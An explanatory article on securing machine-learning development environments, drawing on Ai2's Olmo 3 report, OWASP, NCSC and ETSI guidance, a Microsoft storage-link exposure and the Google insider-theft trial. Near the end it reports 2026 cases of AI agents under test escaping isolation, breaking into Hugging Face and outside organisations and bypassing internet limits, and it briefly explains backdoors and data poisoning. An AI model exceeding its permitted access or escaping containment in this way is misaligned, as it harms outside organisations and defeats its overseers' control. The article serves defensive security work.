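# Securing the machine-learning development environment

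## What a machine-learning development environment holds and who attacks it

A machine-learning development environment is the set of machines, storage, accounts and software with which a team builds, trains and tests a model before release. It holds the training data, the weights (or parameters), which are the numbers that training produces, and the technical documentation, such as designs, configurations and training recipes, that would let someone else repeat the work. Almost every team that builds a large model also brings in software, datasets and whole models made by other people. Securing the environment therefore means stopping valuable material from leaving and harmful material from entering. These goals conflict because the outside material usually has to run beside the valuable material.

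Companies that sell models rarely describe their development environments in detail. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute in Seattle, did so for Olmo 3, a family of language models it released in late 2025. A commercial developer holds the same kinds of things at the same stages, but intends to keep most of them private, whereas Ai2 always meant to publish nearly everything.

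### One model from collection to release

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes starting from 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, containing 252.6 billion documents. Ai2's own crawler gathered another 238 million PDFs, mostly from academic sites. Code came from Stack-Edu, an outside selection of public code repositories. One batch of scientific papers came from the dataset Proof-Pile-2, whose makers had taken it from another dataset, RedPajama. At this point the environment holds a huge amount of text that no person has read, and the people working on it are data engineers.

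During cleaning, filters for spam, adult content, unusual lengths and languages other than English cut the web documents to 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates cut them to 9.7 billion. The PDFs needed more care because some contained personal information. Human annotators identified the types of document that were never meant for the public, and two versions of Gemma 3, a Google model whose weights anyone can download, then sorted the collection. A bank statement had to be removed even if it contained the same personal facts, such as an employer's name, as a conference paper that could stay. The filter removed 4.9% of the PDFs, nearly eight million documents. While the raw collection stays on disk, the environment therefore contains more sensitive material than the finished training set does. Ai2 had found these files on the open web, where others could find them too, but a hospital that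 trains on its own patient records holds data that was not already public.

To decide how much of each kind of text to use, the team then trained many very small models, each on a different blend, and used their scores to predict the best blend. The resulting recipe would fit on a few sheets of paper. The final blend came to 5.93 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), about three quarters of them from web pages, with the best-rated pages repeated up to seven times.

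Training ran on a cluster of up to 1,024 H100 graphics processors (GPUs). The main run lasted about 44 days, including crashes. A second, shorter run used 100 billion tokens of mathematics, code, questions and worked reasoning, and a third used long documents. Post-training, which turns the raw model into one that follows instructions or reasons step by step, then took about nine days. Much of the material for the second run came from outside, including reasoning generated by other developers' models, such as Google's Gemini and Alibaba's QwQ. Outside software such as PyTorch, a widely used training library, ran on the GPUs.

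Throughout training, the system saved checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at a given moment. The team averaged four of them at a time to judge progress, and in one post-training stage it trained four candidate models in parallel. Many copies of the weights therefore exist weeks before the model is finished, and a thief doesn't have to wait for the final version. Researchers who compare candidates need access to these copies, and so do the administrators who restart a crashed run. The paper has more than sixty authors at nine institutions, which gives some idea of how many people such a project involves, though not of who could open which files.

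During testing, Ettinger and colleagues found an unexpected problem in their model's supply chain (all the outside software, models, data, services and hardware that go into a model). Existing datasets such as Flan, a collection of instructions and answers, contained questions from the benchmarks they were using to grade the model, in some cases complete test sets. They removed over 60,000 examples for one reading benchmark. Once the leaked questions were gone, several scores fell, others barely changed, and the score on a school mathematics test improved. The leak was not an attack, but an attacker would use the same route. The team could clean the data only because it had the benchmark questions to search for, and a defender looking for deliberately poisoned examples has no such list.

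Ai2 published the weights, intermediate checkpoints, data, code and training logs at release. That left little to steal, but anyone who downloads a copy still has reason to care whether someone has altered it.

### What theft and tampering cost

Most developers release far less, even those who publish their weights, so they still have plenty to protect. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) notes that open-weight releases often lack the exact data mixture, the filtering pipeline, the training order, the logs and the rejected data sources. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), an audit of 41 model entries from 17 families, also separates access to weights from access to training data, code and development documentation.

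OWASP is a volunteer organisation that writes free security guidance, including the AI Exchange. The assets in the table follow the Exchange's *Development-time threats*, which lists training and test data, model parameters and technical documentation, and includes source code and configuration as a further target.

| Asset | What a thief gains | What tampering does |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Personal records or company secrets; the labour of collection and cleaning | Changes what the model learns, perhaps only for inputs that the attacker picks |
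| Test data | Any secrets in it, and the questions with which to train a model to the test | Makes a faulty model look sound |
| Weights | A working model, and a private copy on which to rehearse attacks | Changes the model's behaviour directly and leaves the training data clean |
| Code and configuration | The method for preparing data and running the training | Affects every model that the code trains afterwards |
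| Technical documentation | The results of experiments that a rival would otherwise pay for | Misleads the people who rebuild, check or repair the model |

In Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues estimate that the 56 days from the start of training to the evaluation of their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model cost $2.75 million, assuming $2 per GPU-hour. That figure leaves out the research that produced the training recipe. Someone who stole the final weights would avoid the $2.75 million, while someone who stole the recipe would still have to pay for computing but would avoid the cost of the research, which may well be larger for a developer at the front of the field.

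Stealing a model can also help an attacker prepare a second attack. OWASP points out that an attacker with a stolen copy can test many inputs without facing the rate limits and monitoring that protect the public service. *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022), from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warns that an attacker could use even a description of the architecture to build a stand-in model and develop attacks on it. The same guidance acknowledges that openness helps the whole field, and it asks developers to weigh that benefit against the risk. Ai2 strongly favored openness in making this tradeoff.

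The cost of tampering is harder to estimate because tampering can go unnoticed. A small change can be enough to alter a model. In one small training run, a team at Ai2 experimented with adding the special markers that separate the turns of a chat. The model's score on a school mathematics test fell from 49.43 to 0, mainly because it had begun to print the markers and the grading program could no longer read its answers. A team would notice a failure that large the same day, so an attacker would rather plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. One way to do so is data poisoning, which means altering the training data so that the model learns something the attacker wants. According to OWASP, backdoors survive inspection because people cannot tell what the weights mean by reading them, and testers mostly try ordinary inputs. A team that finds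 a backdoor has to go back to a clean checkpoint, if it can tell which checkpoints are clean, and pay to repeat the training from there.

### Why ordinary software practice does not fit

A team that writes a payroll system, for example, normally develops it with made-up employee records. The real salaries are kept in production, the live system that customers use, which also has the strictest controls. The developers' machines hold source code and often passwords, so a break-in there can do harm, but it does not usually expose the customers' records.

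OWASP lists seven ways in which machine learning departs from this picture:

1. The development data is real and typically sensitive, because a model has to learn from real data.
2. An attacker who alters data, code, configuration or parameters can change how the model behaves.
3. Code, configuration and parameters are critical intellectual property.
4. Suppliers provide data, models, model hosting and tools for AI agents as well as code.
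5. Outside software runs inside the engineering environment, where a malicious component could reach the assets.
6. Some of that software, such as data-processing libraries or the training framework, may run only during development.
7. Several organisations may build a model together, for instance by merging separately trained add-ons or by sending a model to an outside conversion service.

Some of these are not unique to machine learning. Source code is a trade secret at many software firms, and every programmer runs other people's tools. The combination of the first item with the fifth and sixth is unusual. An infected data-processing library in a training environment can expose real records and perhaps the weights, whereas on the payroll developer's machine it would expose invented salaries. If the library never ships with the finished product, a security check of the product will miss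 it.

NCSC had made much the same observation in 2022. It wrote that the training stage brings valuable assets together with external inputs such as software and pre-trained models, which makes the environment a high-value target with several ways in. Damage done there can persist throughout the model's life. A later edition, *Machine learning principles*, warns that work begun in a loosely secured research environment can pick up vulnerabilities that are hard to remove when the team wants to turn it into a product.

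Neither edition specifically covers reinforcement learning, a form of training in which the model tries things and gets rewarded for good results. The omission matters more now than it did in 2022. Ai2's final reinforcement-learning runs for its large reasoning model took about five days, and the team later continued the best one for another 21 days on 224 GPUs. OWASP briefly addresses this stage, asking developers to restrict and track changes to reward functions and human-feedback data, because editing these shapes the model as surely as editing its training text does.

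### Who attacks

Criminals mostly want things they can turn into money: personal data, company secrets they can threaten to publish, and passwords to other systems. Intelligence services and other state attackers can be patient, and they may want the weights or designs for their own country's use. OWASP also mentions competitors, who can save years of work by stealing a model or recipe.

Insiders already have a valid account and know where things are, while outside attackers must work to get both. They include people whom a company may not think of as insiders. NCSC points to the workers who label training examples, because whoever creates or labels the data directly influences what the model does. It recommends vetting labellers according to how much harm a wrong label could cause. Where vetting is impractical, it suggests splitting the dataset so that no single labeller has access to most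 of it.

Staff do some of the same damage by accident. An engineer may leave a storage folder open to the internet, or a tired labeller may mislabel images. Sometimes no one is at fault. NCSC notes that files can become corrupted in storage or during transfer without causing an error message, so training continues and produces a worse model.

A supplier may be dishonest, or an honest supplier may be broken into by someone else, and the customer sees little difference. According to *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with partner agencies in the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, bad data can compromise the models trained on it and then further models built on those. The agencies want suppliers to certify that their data and models contain no known compromised data. This certification is useful, but it cannot rule out intrusions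 the supplier has not discovered.

These groups overlap. A criminal gang may come in through a supplier, and a foreign government may recruit an employee. Knowing what a person or program could do with its current permissions is often more useful to a defender than knowing an attacker's motive.

### Encryption, hashes, logging and least privilege

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Encryption at rest protects stored files, so a thief who steals an encrypted drive of training data can't read it. Encryption in transit protects data as it moves, such as when a company sends its documents to a cloud provider to adapt a hosted model. NSA calls AES-256, a standard encryption method, the de facto industry choice. Data in use is harder to protect because a GPU normally computes on unencrypted numbers, so during training an administrator with enough control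 over the machine could copy the weights from memory. Confidential computing aims to close that gap with special hardware. Encryption at rest also doesn't stop an engineer, or a thief with the engineer's password, because the system routinely unlocks the files for them.

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. Identical files give identical hashes, so Ettinger and colleagues used hashes to find exact duplicates, which made up 67% of their filtered web documents. Hashes can also reveal tampering. A team can record a checkpoint's hash on Monday and compute it again on Friday before resuming training. If anyone has changed even one of 32 billion weights, the hashes will differ. The same check works on outside data. OWASP gives the example of LAION-400M, an image dataset that consists of web addresses, where the picture at an address can change after the dataset's makers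 have looked at it. A hash recorded for each picture would expose the swap, but it would not expose a picture that was already malicious when they recorded its hash. Hashes also don't help if the attacker can overwrite the recorded ones, which is one reason NSA wants each person who revises a dataset to sign the change cryptographically.

Logging records who opened or changed what, and when. OWASP suggests a simple use, which is to look for changes to data outside office hours. But datasets change constantly for good reasons, and NCSC concedes that this makes a malicious edit hard to tell from a legitimate update. Ai2's PDF collection shrank from 238 million documents to 108 million over several rounds of legitimate cleaning, and a few hundred swapped files would go unnoticed in a change that large. A useful log therefore has to tie each change to a named person and a reason, and the team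 has to keep older versions it can restore.

Least privilege means giving each person or program only the access that its task requires. The program that removes personal information from PDFs has to read the raw files and write the cleaned ones, so it should not have access to checkpoints. For especially sensitive actions, such as copying the final weights, NCSC suggests two-person controls so that one stolen account is not enough. Least privilege is hard to maintain in a research group because software normally runs with the permissions of whoever starts it. When a researcher who can read both the training data and the weights installs an outside library, that library can read both as well, whatever its task. Restricting each employee's permissions does not solve this on its own, which is why OWASP also advises developers to keep sensitive assets in separate areas with their own access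 rules.

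## The OWASP AI Exchange's design for restricted areas

Under OWASP's "segregate data" control, a developer stores training data, test data, weights and technical documentation in separate areas, hardens each area to suit its contents, and limits access to people who work with them directly. In practice, each area usually has its own storage, encryption keys and network segment. An infected library in the data preparation area can still read the records there, but the weights are stored elsewhere.

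The Exchange lists four controls for development besides segregation. General environment security includes encryption, virus scanning and staff screening. Supply chain management covers data, models and software from outside. Confidential computing hides data and weights from model engineers, even during training, and federated learning leaves the data with its owners. Segregation probably changes people's daily work more than the other controls, because it determines who has to ask whom for a file.

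### Five areas in a hospital group

OWASP gives five examples of areas for training data: external sources, application development, data engineering, training and operation. Suppose a group of six hospitals wants a model that marks possible tumours on chest scans.

The external area holds anything the group did not make itself, such as a licensed set of scans from a foreign university and a pretrained image model. These files stay there until someone has checked them, and nobody opens them on a machine that also holds patient records.

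The group's own scans arrive in the data engineering area from the hospital archive with names, dates of birth and radiologists' notes attached. Data engineers remove the identifying details, match each scan to the biopsy result that shows whether the patient had a tumour, and discard unreadable images. This area holds the project's most private material, but a thief would not find the model there.

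The finished dataset then moves to the training area, where model engineers produce the weights. OWASP sees a particular benefit in isolating this area because the team can check data at the entrance. Every dataset has to pass this point, including any that a supplier may have poisoned or someone may have altered during preparation. The hospital group could compare the files' hashes with those its data engineers signed, and count how many diagnoses have changed since the last version. If the model engineers trained straight from a shared folder that anyone could edit, the group would have no fixed moment to make these comparisons.

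Application developers build the screen on which a radiologist sees the marked scan. They need some real scans because they can't learn from made-up images how the screen will display a metal implant or a scan saved sideways. OWASP notes that such engineers may need actual training data without needing the right to change it, so the group gives them read-only copies of a few hundred scans with the names removed.

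The operation area covers the working hospital and its archive. Here the model reads new scans and radiologists correct its mistakes. Their corrections are good training material for the next version. OWASP warns that when a model keeps learning from live data, part of its training set is in the live system and still needs the same protection. The warning also covers documents that a language model looks up before it answers. If the hospitals later add a chatbot that consults a folder of treatment guidelines, anyone who can edit the folder can change the chatbot's advice without touching the model.

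The five areas cover only training data, and the Exchange leaves developers to decide where the other assets go. The hospital group might keep the weights and the training recipe in the training area and deny the people who tune the model access to the test scans. Benchmark questions got into Ai2's training data, which is a good reason for this extra restriction.

The table gives one possible set of rights over data and weights. The last two rows are for programs, because people in this design don't move files between areas by hand.

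| Role | External sources | Application development | Data engineering | Training | Operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside supplier | Write | None | None | None | None |
| Data engineer | Read | None | Read and write | None | Read |
| Model engineer | None | None | None | Read and write | None |
| Application developer | None | Read | None | None | None |
| Radiologist | None | None | None | None | Read and write |
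| Dataset transfer program | None | Write | Read | Write | None |
| Model release program | None | None | None | Read | Write |

The dataset transfer program should be trusted less than any person in the table, because whoever controls it can write to the training area. Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, which the British government commissioned, recommends strict role-based permissions and approvals for updates that run through automated pipelines, and an alert whenever someone changes data or a model outside the approved process. For reward functions and human-feedback data, OWASP wants different people to write a change, review it and put it into use.

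Sotiropoulos gives the example of a company that trains a fraud detector. Data scientists can access the training data, machine-learning engineers can tune the model, and the limits apply to programs as well as to people who log in. Read strictly, this split would be tighter than the hospital table, where a model engineer can open the scans. Under the strict version, she would submit a training job that reads the scans and get back only the scores. This would protect patients better, but it would make it harder for her to notice that the model has learned to recognise one hospital's printed label in the corner of the image instead of the tumour.

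### What a stolen account can reach

Suppose the hospital group never divided its environment, and everyone on the project uses one storage account and can read and write all of it. A thief then tricks an application developer into typing a password on a fake login page.

The thief logs in with the stolen account and copies the raw scans with the patients' names, the latest checkpoints and the document that describes how to train them. The account also has write access, so the thief changes the recorded diagnosis on a few hundred scans that share a small visual feature. The next training run then teaches the model to miss tumours wherever that feature appears. In the logs, the changes appear as edits by an authorised project member.

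With the restricted areas in place, the same stolen password gives access to only a few hundred scans without names and the code for the radiologist's screen. The thief can't list the folders in the training area or edit a diagnosis there. The hospital group still has to report the leak, because scans without names are still medical images of real people, but only hundreds of images leaked and the model is intact.

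Someone who steals an application developer's account could still do harm even if the training data is isolated. The developer writes the code for the screen that radiologists see, so the thief could alter that code to hide the model's marks. Only a second person's review of the code would catch this. The thief may also find a password that a colleague left in the code, and the harm would then depend on what that password opens.

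The result also depends on whose account the thief gets. A data engineer's password still exposes named patients, and a model engineer's still exposes the weights. Administrators who look after all five areas can usually open all five. Shared systems can also give access to more than one area. One example is a build pipeline, the automated system that tests and publishes software. If the same pipeline publishes the radiologist's screen and starts training runs, a developer who can change its instructions may have a way into the training area that the table doesn't show. A team that draws up such a table should therefore check it against what each account can actually reach.

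Segregation also doesn't stop people from misusing legitimate access, as an employee did in the theft of Google's AI documents. Limiting how much data can leave the area that holds the weights addresses some of that risk.

### The gap in ISO 27002 and what later guidance asks for

Separating environments is an old idea in software, and ISO 27002, an international catalogue of security controls, includes it as control 8.31, "Separation of development, test and production environments". OWASP judges that this control covers data segregation only partly, because separating production from development usually leaves a machine-learning team's sensitive data in the development environment.

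The hospital group could satisfy a simple reading of 8.31 by separating its live hospital systems from a single large development environment. But every programmer on the project could still open every scan in the training set. OWASP recommends restricting access to the data within development, and then dividing development further, because some developers never process data.

The Exchange also notes that ISO 27001, the companion standard for managing a company's security as a whole, does not explicitly cover the development environment. This gap is easy to close if a company already keeps a list of assets to protect. It can add its machine-learning assets to the list, and its existing procedures will then apply to them.

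Government guidance has moved in the same direction and become firmer. *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which Britain's NCSC and America's CISA published in 2023 with partners in many other countries, says in a single sentence that providers should apply "appropriate segregation of environments holding sensitive code or data" in research and development as well as deployment. The sentence is in the chapter on deployment, where a team that has only begun to train its model might not look.

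The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is more definite. It says developers "shall" create dedicated environments for development and model tuning, with technical controls that enforce separation and least privilege. Training data from non-public sources shall be present only in the training and development environments. The code is voluntary, so "shall" marks what a company must do to claim that it follows the code.

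This rule is awkward for the hospital group because its scans start in the live archive and must stay there for doctors to use. The rule probably makes most sense if a scan in the archive counts as a patient record and only the copy in the project counts as training data. A model that learned continuously inside the live hospital system would be harder to reconcile with the rule. OWASP accepts that such systems exist and asks for protection wherever the data is, which seems more workable.

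The British government wrote its code as a draft for an international standard. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) first published that standard as a technical specification in April 2025, then adopted it as a full European Standard, EN 304 223, on 8 December 2025. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), the European Standard, repeats the British wording in its provision on separate environments. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and to withdraw any conflicting national standard. The Estonian edition, EVS's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), took effect on 31 December 2025, and iTeh's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026) lists the Slovenian edition as published a week later. Version 2.1.1 of December 2025 appears to be the current text.

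National adoption does not make the standard law, and the Estonian catalogue lists no directive or regulation for it. ETSI also exempts academics who build and test systems only for research, as the British government did in its code. That exemption could matter to the hospital group, because a university radiology department might well start the project before anyone decides to use the model on patients, and NCSC has warned about the vulnerabilities such projects carry. In *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026), techUK, a British technology trade association, expected the UK code to change soon to match the standard.

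The standard doesn't specify how a developer should build the separation, which matters when several areas share the same expensive processors. A companion specification, TS 104 033, covers the underlying computing platforms. According to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* (2026), it prohibits remote access to root accounts, which have complete control of a machine, and calls for shared GPUs to keep users and workloads isolated from one another. Without that isolation, data could leak between two areas through the memory of a shared GPU, even if their storage is separate.

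All three documents also call for records. NCSC and CISA want developers to record where training data came from, what the model is for, its limits and likely failures, how long they will keep the data, and the hashes or signatures of the files. For data collected from the public web, the UK government and ETSI want developers to record at least the address of each page and the date and time of collection. They explain that a team will most likely discover poisoned data after training, if at all, and that these records let it check whether its data includes a dataset that someone else has reported as poisoned.

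ETSI wants developers to share this documentation with the organisations that run the model and those responsible for the data, but OWASP counts technical documentation among the assets to restrict. The hospital group would probably need two sets. The six hospitals would receive a description of the data sources, the intended use and the known failures, and the full recipe would stay in the training area.

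### An over-broad link and agents that got out

In 2023, an incident at Microsoft showed how a single link can undo the separation between public and private files. Microsoft's AI research division ran a public repository called robust-models-transfer, which offered code and models for image recognition. Its maintainers shared files through an Azure shared access signature, a web link that carries its own permissions. Anyone with the link has those permissions, regardless of their role or whether they work for the company.

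The creator of such a link can limit it to particular files. This one opened the whole storage account, including 38 terabytes of private files, according to Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, which the AI Incident Database reproduces. Wiz, a cloud security company, found the link while scanning the internet for misconfigured storage. SecurityWeek reported that the private files included backups of two employees' workstations, private keys, passwords and over 30,000 internal Teams messages. The personal backups should have been kept in a separate storage account from the public downloads.

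Security Boulevard's *Microsoft AI Researchers Exposed 38TB Private Info* (2023) quotes the Wiz researchers as saying that the link gave "full control", so a visitor could have deleted or overwritten files as well as read them. The account was used partly to distribute models, so an attacker could have replaced one that other people would then download. There is no sign in these reports that anyone did.

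Fortune (2023) reported that Wiz found the link on 22 June 2023 and alerted Microsoft, which later said the exposure had involved no customer data and had put no other internal services at risk. According to Microsoft (2023), its own scanning system had detected the link, but the finding had wrongly been marked as a false alarm. The company corrected the fault and widened its scans to flag links with excessive permissions or distant expiry dates.

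Better scanning helps, but keeping only public files in the storage account would have made the same mistake almost harmless. Visitors might still have been able to overwrite the models, so the link should also have been read-only. OWASP's five examples don't include an area for files awaiting public release, and a team that releases models would do well to add one.

In 2026 there were failures of a different kind, which began inside the restricted area. Developers test AI agents, models that can run programs and act on their own, in environments meant to keep them away from real systems, but on several occasions the agents reached outside systems anyway. In July, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, the public site from which many developers download models and datasets. METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, found that about 700 of some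 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

Most of the changes that followed were pauses. OpenAI suspended part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, according to Axios in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and stopped using its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. In September another OpenAI agent got past the limits on its internet access during training. OpenAI stopped that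 run and paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) that OpenAI would resume only once it was confident it had further safeguards.

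An access table like the hospital group's assumes that whoever holds access rights will behave predictably. People mostly keep to their jobs, and simple programs do the same thing every time, but these cases suggest that an agent under test may try anything its surroundings technically permit. The agent therefore needs its own area with nothing valuable in it, and the team has to test whether that area is closed before the agent starts work.

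### What the division costs

NCSC and CISA concede that building security into a system from the start "requires significant resources", but argue that it prevents costly redesigns later. They give no figures for the resources needed or the savings. The burden of segregation in particular has to be estimated from how people would work day to day.

Delay is the most obvious drawback of restricted areas. A model engineer at the hospital group notices that a scan has the wrong diagnosis. In a shared folder, she could correct it in a minute. With restricted areas, she reports it to a data engineer, who checks the biopsy record, corrects the diagnosis and asks for approval to send a new version to her area. She may have it the next day. Much of the delay is useful, since the person who can see the biopsy record is the right person to change the diagnosis. But research consists largely of small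 corrections and quick trials, and waiting a day for each would slow it badly.

The design also creates more copies of the data. One scan may exist in the archive, the data engineering area, the training area and the sample for application developers, and each area has backups. If a patient withdraws consent, someone has to find every copy. Fewer people can reach most of these copies than could open a single shared folder, but the group has more places to guard and is more likely to forget one. The group could reduce the number of copies by deleting the application developers' sample once the developers have finished with it.

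Workarounds worry security staff most because they can leave an organisation worse off than if it had no restricted areas. An engineer facing a deadline and slow approvals may put the files on a laptop or create a sharing link for a colleague. The restricted areas then look well protected while the data sits somewhere nobody monitors. A quick, dependable transfer program is therefore a security measure, and a team that can afford only one improvement after drawing its boundaries should probably fund this one.

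Not every team needs five areas. If the same three people prepare the data, train the model and write the application, dividing the work by role gains little, because each of them would have access to every area. They could still keep raw patient records apart from everything else and train the model from a separate account that can't install new software. Those two boundaries would prevent much of the harm caused by the stolen password in the undivided hospital, with far less work than the full design.

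Federated learning avoids the central collection by leaving each hospital's scans where they are. A central server sends the current model to each hospital, each hospital trains it on its own scans and sends back the updated model, and the server combines the results and starts again. OWASP judges that this lowers the risk of all the data leaking but raises the risk that some of it will, because there are now six places to break into. Each also has a copy of the model that could be stolen. Whoever controls the central server can manipulate the weights it sends out and reconstruct patients' data from the updates, so the hospitals would need to add noise to their updates or otherwise obscure them. Any one hospital could poison the shared model, and nobody at the centre could inspect its scans to find out. The method makes most sense for hospitals in different countries whose laws prevent them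 from pooling records. A single group that already keeps its scans in one archive has less to gain.

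## The theft of Google's AI documents by an employee

Restricted areas offer much less protection against someone like Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer who was authorised to read confidential documents about the company's AI data centres. Over about a year, he copied more than a thousand files to a personal account while looking for work and then for investors in China. A federal jury in San Francisco convicted him in January 2026. The indictments and trial testimony describe Google's internal safeguards in more detail than companies usually disclose.

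### What Ding could read and what he copied

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its supercomputing data centres. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), the company authorised him to read confidential information about the hardware, the software that manages it and the AI models that run on it. He took notes on all three from his first day. The Wire China, a news magazine that followed the trial, reported that he used the Notes app on his work laptop for all kinds of notes, from a summary of a self-help book to records of Google's chips. He filled the technical notes with text and screenshots from Moma, Google's internal website.

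On 21 May 2022 Ding turned 129 of these notes into PDFs and uploaded them to his personal Google Drive. That month he also had a video call with the chairman of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up, and in June the company offered him the post of chief technology officer. By the end of July he had uploaded nearly 600 documents. He continued uploading at intervals until 2 May 2023, by which time he was setting up his own company, Zhisuan, to sell software for managing large clusters of AI chips.

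The reported size of the theft grew as the case went on. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) put it at more than 500 files, and a year later prosecutors put it at more than 1,000. By the trial they counted 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. They claimed trade secrets in only 105 of those documents, or 2,425 pages.

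### What the documents described

Prosecutors sorted the 105 documents into seven categories. Two covered Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), the chips it designs for machine learning, including their instruction sets and internal specifications. A third covered the software that divides work among TPUs. Two more covered the machines and software that Google builds around GPUs it buys from another company. The last two covered the SmartNIC, a network card that takes over communication work from a server's main processor.

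These parts are needed together because a large model does not fit on one chip. Engineers split the training across thousands of chips, which must exchange results constantly, so a slow connection can leave expensive processors idle. Scheduling software assigns work to the machines. Ding told investors that he could build systems with more than ten thousand chips, roughly ten times as many as Ai2 used for Olmo 3.

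None of the seven categories consisted of model weights. Stolen weights give a thief one finished model, which will probably look dated within a year or two. A thief who learns how to make ten thousand chips work together can use that knowledge to train every later model, provided they can buy the chips.

The two sides at the trial disagreed about how much time the documents would have saved. A prosecutor told the jury that they would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" of a system that had taken Google more than ten years to build, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). Steve Novak, an engineer who testified for the defence, thought it very implausible that anyone could rebuild the system, or even parts of it, from the 105 documents. But the legal news service MLex reported that he also accepted that some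 of the information would be valuable to competitors. These positions are closer than they sound, because a rival can learn from a design document which approach worked and so avoid months of failed experiments, even if it still has to build the system.

The documents' value also depends on who gets them. After one of Ding's job interviews, a recruiter relayed a concern that Google engineers may not adapt well elsewhere because Google develops so much of its own infrastructure. A company without TPUs would likewise have difficulty using documents about them. The GPU material would probably have been more useful to Zhisuan, whose founders had discussed buying Nvidia chips.

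Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding sent the documents to anyone or opened them after uploading them. He did advertise what he knew. One Zhisuan document mentioned Google's ten-thousand-card platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

### How the safeguards performed

Google had guards, cameras and badge readers at its buildings. It required two-factor authentication and checked the identity of every device before letting it onto the network. These measures keep strangers out, but Ding was an employee with a company laptop, so he passed them every day.

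Google also monitored what left its network, but Ding got past this control by copying text and pasting it into notes. Matt Linton, a member of Google's security team, testified that the monitoring software, WebProtect, relied on clues such as the authors' Google identifiers and the folder a document came from. The pasted text no longer carried those clues. Comparing file hashes would also have failed, because each note was a new file. Software that searched for distinctive passages might have caught the copied text, but the uploads also contained 4,374 screenshots, which a program would first have had to convert to text.

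Google's witnesses also pointed to the volume of activity. One system recorded about three trillion data points a day, and the software that tracked uploads and downloads recorded six million events, which is more than any team can read. Still, a rule that flagged anyone who sent a hundred PDFs to a personal account in one day would have caught the first upload without any check of the files' contents. It would also have flagged some innocent people, though outsiders can't easily guess how many.

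Google's systems were also supposed to alert the security team if an employee's badge opened a door in one place while their account connected from another. Ding was in China in early December 2023, raising money for Zhisuan, while his intern scanned his badge in California on the 4th, 6th and 8th. According to The Wire China, his laptop's internet address should have shown where he was, but Google failed to flag the mismatch. It isn't clear whether the alert never fired or somebody ignored it. The intern testified that employees often swiped badges for one another after the company ordered staff back to the office, so the badge records were poor evidence of where anyone was.

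Google also said that it automatically limited network access for employees travelling to China. Ding spent almost five months there from October 2022 and was there again on 2 December 2023, when he uploaded more files from Google's network. The limits evidently did not prevent that upload, and the published accounts don't show why. The limits may not have applied to his account, perhaps because Google didn't know he was abroad, or they may have allowed uploads of this kind.

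Google did notice the December upload. It contained 66 files, some with information about employees, and the security team suspected that Ding might be planning to leave and recruit colleagues. On 8 December an investigator, Bradley Fuller, questioned him by video at 9 a.m. California time, which was 1 a.m. in China. Fuller noticed that the room was very dark and thought Ding was not in the office. Ding said he had wanted evidence of his work at Google and denied having another job. He signed a statement that he had deleted everything, and Fuller closed the case.

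This was probably the most damaging mistake, because Google could have disproved his account with records it already had. A search of his activity over the previous two years would have turned up the earlier uploads. Ding kept his access and his personal copies. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, he downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned on 26 December, which means he did so after signing the statement.

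Three days after the resignation, someone outside Google told the company about a presentation that Ding had given to investors in Beijing. Google suspended his network access within about an hour and then found the earlier uploads in its logs. But it didn't lock his laptop until the next morning, and by then he had entered the campus with a guest badge and deleted thousands of PDFs from the machine. The FBI later found copies in his personal account. Agents searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before his one-way flight to Beijing.

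Apple used logs similarly in the case of an engineer named Wang, reviewing his access to its databases only after he had left. The U.S. Department of Justice alleged that he had accepted a job with a Chinese company's American subsidiary more than four months before he resigned. Another insider had taken material from Google before Ding did. Anthony Levandowski, who worked on its self-driving cars, downloaded thousands of files from a password-protected server and received 18 months in prison for trade-secret theft, according to the Department of Justice.

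### The defence and the outcome in court

Ding's lawyers did not deny that he had copied the documents, but they argued that the documents were not trade secrets. To qualify as a trade secret, information must be secret, its owner must take reasonable measures to protect it, and it must be valuable because others don't have it.

The defence said that many of the 105 documents were open to more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Some carried no confidentiality notice, and Google had already published some of the technology in patents. In her opening statement, defence lawyer Lora Krsulich mentioned a cartoon wrongly marked "Confidential", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). She compared each document to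 one piece of a puzzle and said that the value came from the billions of dollars Google had spent on the whole.

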